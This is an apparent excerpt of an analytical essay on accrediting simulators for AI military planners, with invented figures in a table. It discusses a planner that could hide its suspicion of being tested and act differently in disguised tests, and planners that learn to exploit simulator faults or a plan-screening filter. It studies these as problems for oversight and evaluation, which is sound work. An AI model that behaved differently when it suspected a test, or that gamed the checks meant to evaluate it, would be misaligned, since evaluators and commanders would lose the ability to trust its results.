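Wargames are easy to recognise because they have countries called Red and Blue, tidy reports, and an end date. A test team could replace these features with recorded message traffic, including late, garbled and contradictory reports. It could then require that the planner do little better than chance when asked to separate simulated traffic from real traffic, a criterion that no existing template contains. This fits the official definition of validation, which is based on accuracy from the perspective of the intended use. The planner could also work on real reports alongside a human staff for months, without any authority, so that the start of a war would differ less from what it had seen before. A planner that conceals its suspicions would pass the traffic test, so the team would also need to compare its behaviour in obvious and disguised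 tests.

A small reinforcement learning policy that receives only coordinates has no representation of a test. It may still act differently in war because real coordinates arrive late or not at all, but this is an ordinary gap in the simulator's fidelity.

### Three trial accreditations

An official could try to accredit the air-campaign simulator for three jobs. All figures in the table are invented.

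| | Training a planner | Screening out bad plans | Certifying a planner for command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Give the planner practice, without citing its scores as evidence of skill | Reject plans that fail even under generous assumptions, without ranking the rest | Estimate how well the planner would run a ten-day campaign if no staff checked its decisions |
| Referent | Live tests and exercise records for movement, sensors, weapons and supply | Known limits, such as fuel use, record sortie rates and surveyed terrain | Well-recorded campaigns resembling the planned one |
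| Acceptability criteria | Experts find no impossible action in 60 winning plans | The simulator rejects none of 300 schedules that real units carried out | Simulated losses are within 20% of real ones, and fewer than 1% of campaigns include a disastrous decision |
| Main uncertainty | Exploits that the experts miss | Whether the simulator is generous to the plan in every respect | The enemy's decisions, and errors in the conditions the planner seeks out |
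| Result | Holds if the planner faces a separate test | Holds if the planner never trains against the screen | Fails at the referent |

#### Training a planner

An error in a training simulator causes harm only if the planner learns to rely on that error and nobody notices before the planner is used. The accrediting official can therefore accept a fairly rough simulator. If experts examine 60 randomly chosen winning plans and find no impossible actions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such plans contain an impossible action.

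That figure assumes the experts notice every exploit. The team can test this assumption by planting faults in a spare copy of the simulator. If the planner exploits 12 of them and the experts spot 9, the experts have missed a quarter, and the 5% becomes about 6.5%. Accidental faults are probably harder to spot than planted ones, so the real figure would be higher.

The training accreditation is valid, but it leaves the difficult part of the problem to whoever tests the planner next. An official who signs it should not assume that somebody else will find a good test.

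#### Screening out bad plans

Screening uses the argument from a favourable case, which Hodges considered legitimate even with a bad model. Suppose a plan needs 300 sorties a day from 80 aircraft, or 3.75 per aircraft. If the simulator allows each aircraft three a day, which is more than the squadrons have ever managed, and the plan still fails for lack of sorties, the staff can safely reject it. Air forces can test the simulator on the many flying schedules that real units have completed. If it accepts all 300 schedules tested, it probably rejects fewer than 1% of workable schedules of that kind.

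An assumption can favor one plan and disadvantage another. Clear weather helps a plan that depends on bombing but hurts one that depends on hiding under cloud. So the staff has to choose assumptions to suit each plan, and it can't reject a plan for failing under assumptions chosen for a different one.

Passing the screen is weak evidence that a plan is good. Suppose 20 of a planner's 100 plans are good, and the screen accepts all of those and rejects 70% of the bad ones. It passes 44 plans, of which 20 (45%) are good, a useful improvement on the original 20%. But if the planner trains against the screen, it will learn what gets through. If the screen then rejects only 10% of the bad plans, it passes 92, of which 22% are good, which is almost no improvement. A generous screen is especially easy to exploit because it was built to accept doubtful plans.

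#### Certifying a planner for command

The third accreditation fails before anyone can apply the criteria, because no well-recorded campaign resembles a modern air war against China.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of campaigns include a disastrous decision, testers would need to run about 300 campaigns without one. The simulator might finish these overnight, but the results would depend on a simulated enemy that nobody has validated.

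The usual substitutes for live data, such as physical laws and tests of separate parts, can support a simulator's results for aircraft and fuel, but they can't establish how an enemy commander will respond to a strategy that no human has tried. The Department of Defense's simulation manual allows accreditation to be denied for lack of live data, and it should be denied here.

The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals and holds commanders responsible, so an AI planner could not formally take a commander's place. But a commander who signs every plan because there is no time to check it has in practice handed the decision to the planner, so the evidence needed is the same as if the planner had signed.

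The failure does not apply to every task. An official might certify a planner to run a week of peacetime supply convoys, because its plan can be compared with hundreds of past weeks and a mistake would show up within days.

### The comparison with human officers

One reply is that armed forces already entrust campaigns to people who trained in unvalidated games. Nobody has accredited a staff college's wargame for predicting who will be a good general, and no general has fought 300 campaigns. If no human commander could meet this standard, it may be the wrong one for AI.

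The reply is right that the alternative to an AI planner is a fallible staff, but it is less convincing about training. An officer who played 20 wargames a year for 20 years would play 400. The Army's OpSim agent trained on more than 200,000 battles and had no other source of knowledge about war. An officer who finds that tanks can cross a ravine in a game knows from experience that real ones can't. A language model may have learned this from text, but if developers then train it to maximise a simulated score, they reward it for acting against what it learned.

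People also learn the wrong lessons from bad simulations. Davis and Blumenthal described officers who had learned from their wargames to undervalue surprise. Their example supports building better games and weakens the claim that training people in unvalidated ones has done no damage.

Armies choose generals by watching them command small units, then larger ones, rather than by their scores in one game, and can dismiss those who fail. Even so, commanders who did well in peacetime have often done badly in war. An AI planner could build up a similar record, starting with supply schedules and moving on to parts of exercises. But a force might use the same planner in five headquarters, where a single exploit could mislead all of them. If five generals each had a 20% chance of making a certain mistake, and their judgements were independent, the chance of all five making it would be about 0.03%.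 The judgements of generals who share a doctrine aren't independent, but they differ more than those of five copies of one program.

A fair comparison would give human staffs and the planner the same information, time and unseen problems, and have people judge the plans without knowing who produced them. This could show that the planner is better than the staff at producing plans that experts respect, but not which plans, human or AI, would work. The comparison is therefore a good reason to let an AI planner compete as an adviser, but not to accredit the simulator, because the simulator's accuracy doesn't depend on how well officers plan.

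### Accreditation as a judgement of risk

A defender of the process could also point out that accreditation is an official's judgment about risk and was never meant to be proof. The official may knowingly accept an imperfect simulator. Refusing one also carries risks, because an enemy with a faster planner might attack first.

This is a correct account of accreditation, and it is why the first two trials could succeed with modest evidence. But judging a risk requires some idea of how likely the simulator is to be wrong. Suppose a human staff's plan has a 60% chance of success. The AI's plan has a 65% chance if the simulator is right about the enemy and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The AI's plan is the better choice only if the probability p that the simulator is wrong satisfies

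65(1 − p) + 30p > 60

which means p must be less than about 14%. For a missile model, live firings can help to show whether the probability is nearer 5% or 50%. For a model of a Chinese commander's response to a new strategy, experts could offer figures on either side of 14%, and no available test would show who was right.

A commander who is losing a war might reasonably risk using the planner even if the simulator has not been shown to be adequate. That would be a command decision, and the commander would be responsible for it. Calling it accreditation would mislead everyone who later relied on the planner into thinking that somebody had checked the simulator and found it good enough.

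### Whether narrow uses are enough

The best reply is that nobody needs the third accreditation. A planner is already useful if it suggests ideas, plays a tough opponent and rejects unworkable plans, while people still choose the plan. The simulators for those uses can be accredited or need only limited evidence.

Accreditation works as long as the simulator's use stays narrow, but the need for speed puts pressure on that limit. If a single officer had reviewed all of Central Command's roughly 1,000 AI-generated targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, the officer would have had 86 seconds for each. A staff that receives 30 AI plans with an hour left before a deadline will be tempted to take the top-ranked plan, even if the simulator isn't accredited to rank them.

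An armed force can measure whether commanders are approving the planner's proposals without scrutiny by recording how often they change or reject them, and by inserting seriously faulty plans in exercises to see who notices. If officers approve 19 of 20 faulty plans, the planner is in effect in command, regardless of the intended-use statement, and the accreditation no longer describes the actual use. Instruction 5000.61 sets out no procedure for checking, a year after accreditation, that people still use a simulator as its accreditation allows.

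Accrediting several simulators separately for narrow uses also doesn't accredit them for use together. An official might approve one simulator for planning air refuelling, another for convoys and a third for air defence, each with good evidence. If an AI planner combines all three into a campaign, it can put the tankers where the air-defence model assumes there are no friendly aircraft. Following the simulation manual's rules for linked models would reveal this conflict, but those rules apply only to official tests. Only the general instruction would cover a headquarters that joined the three simulators for its own planning.
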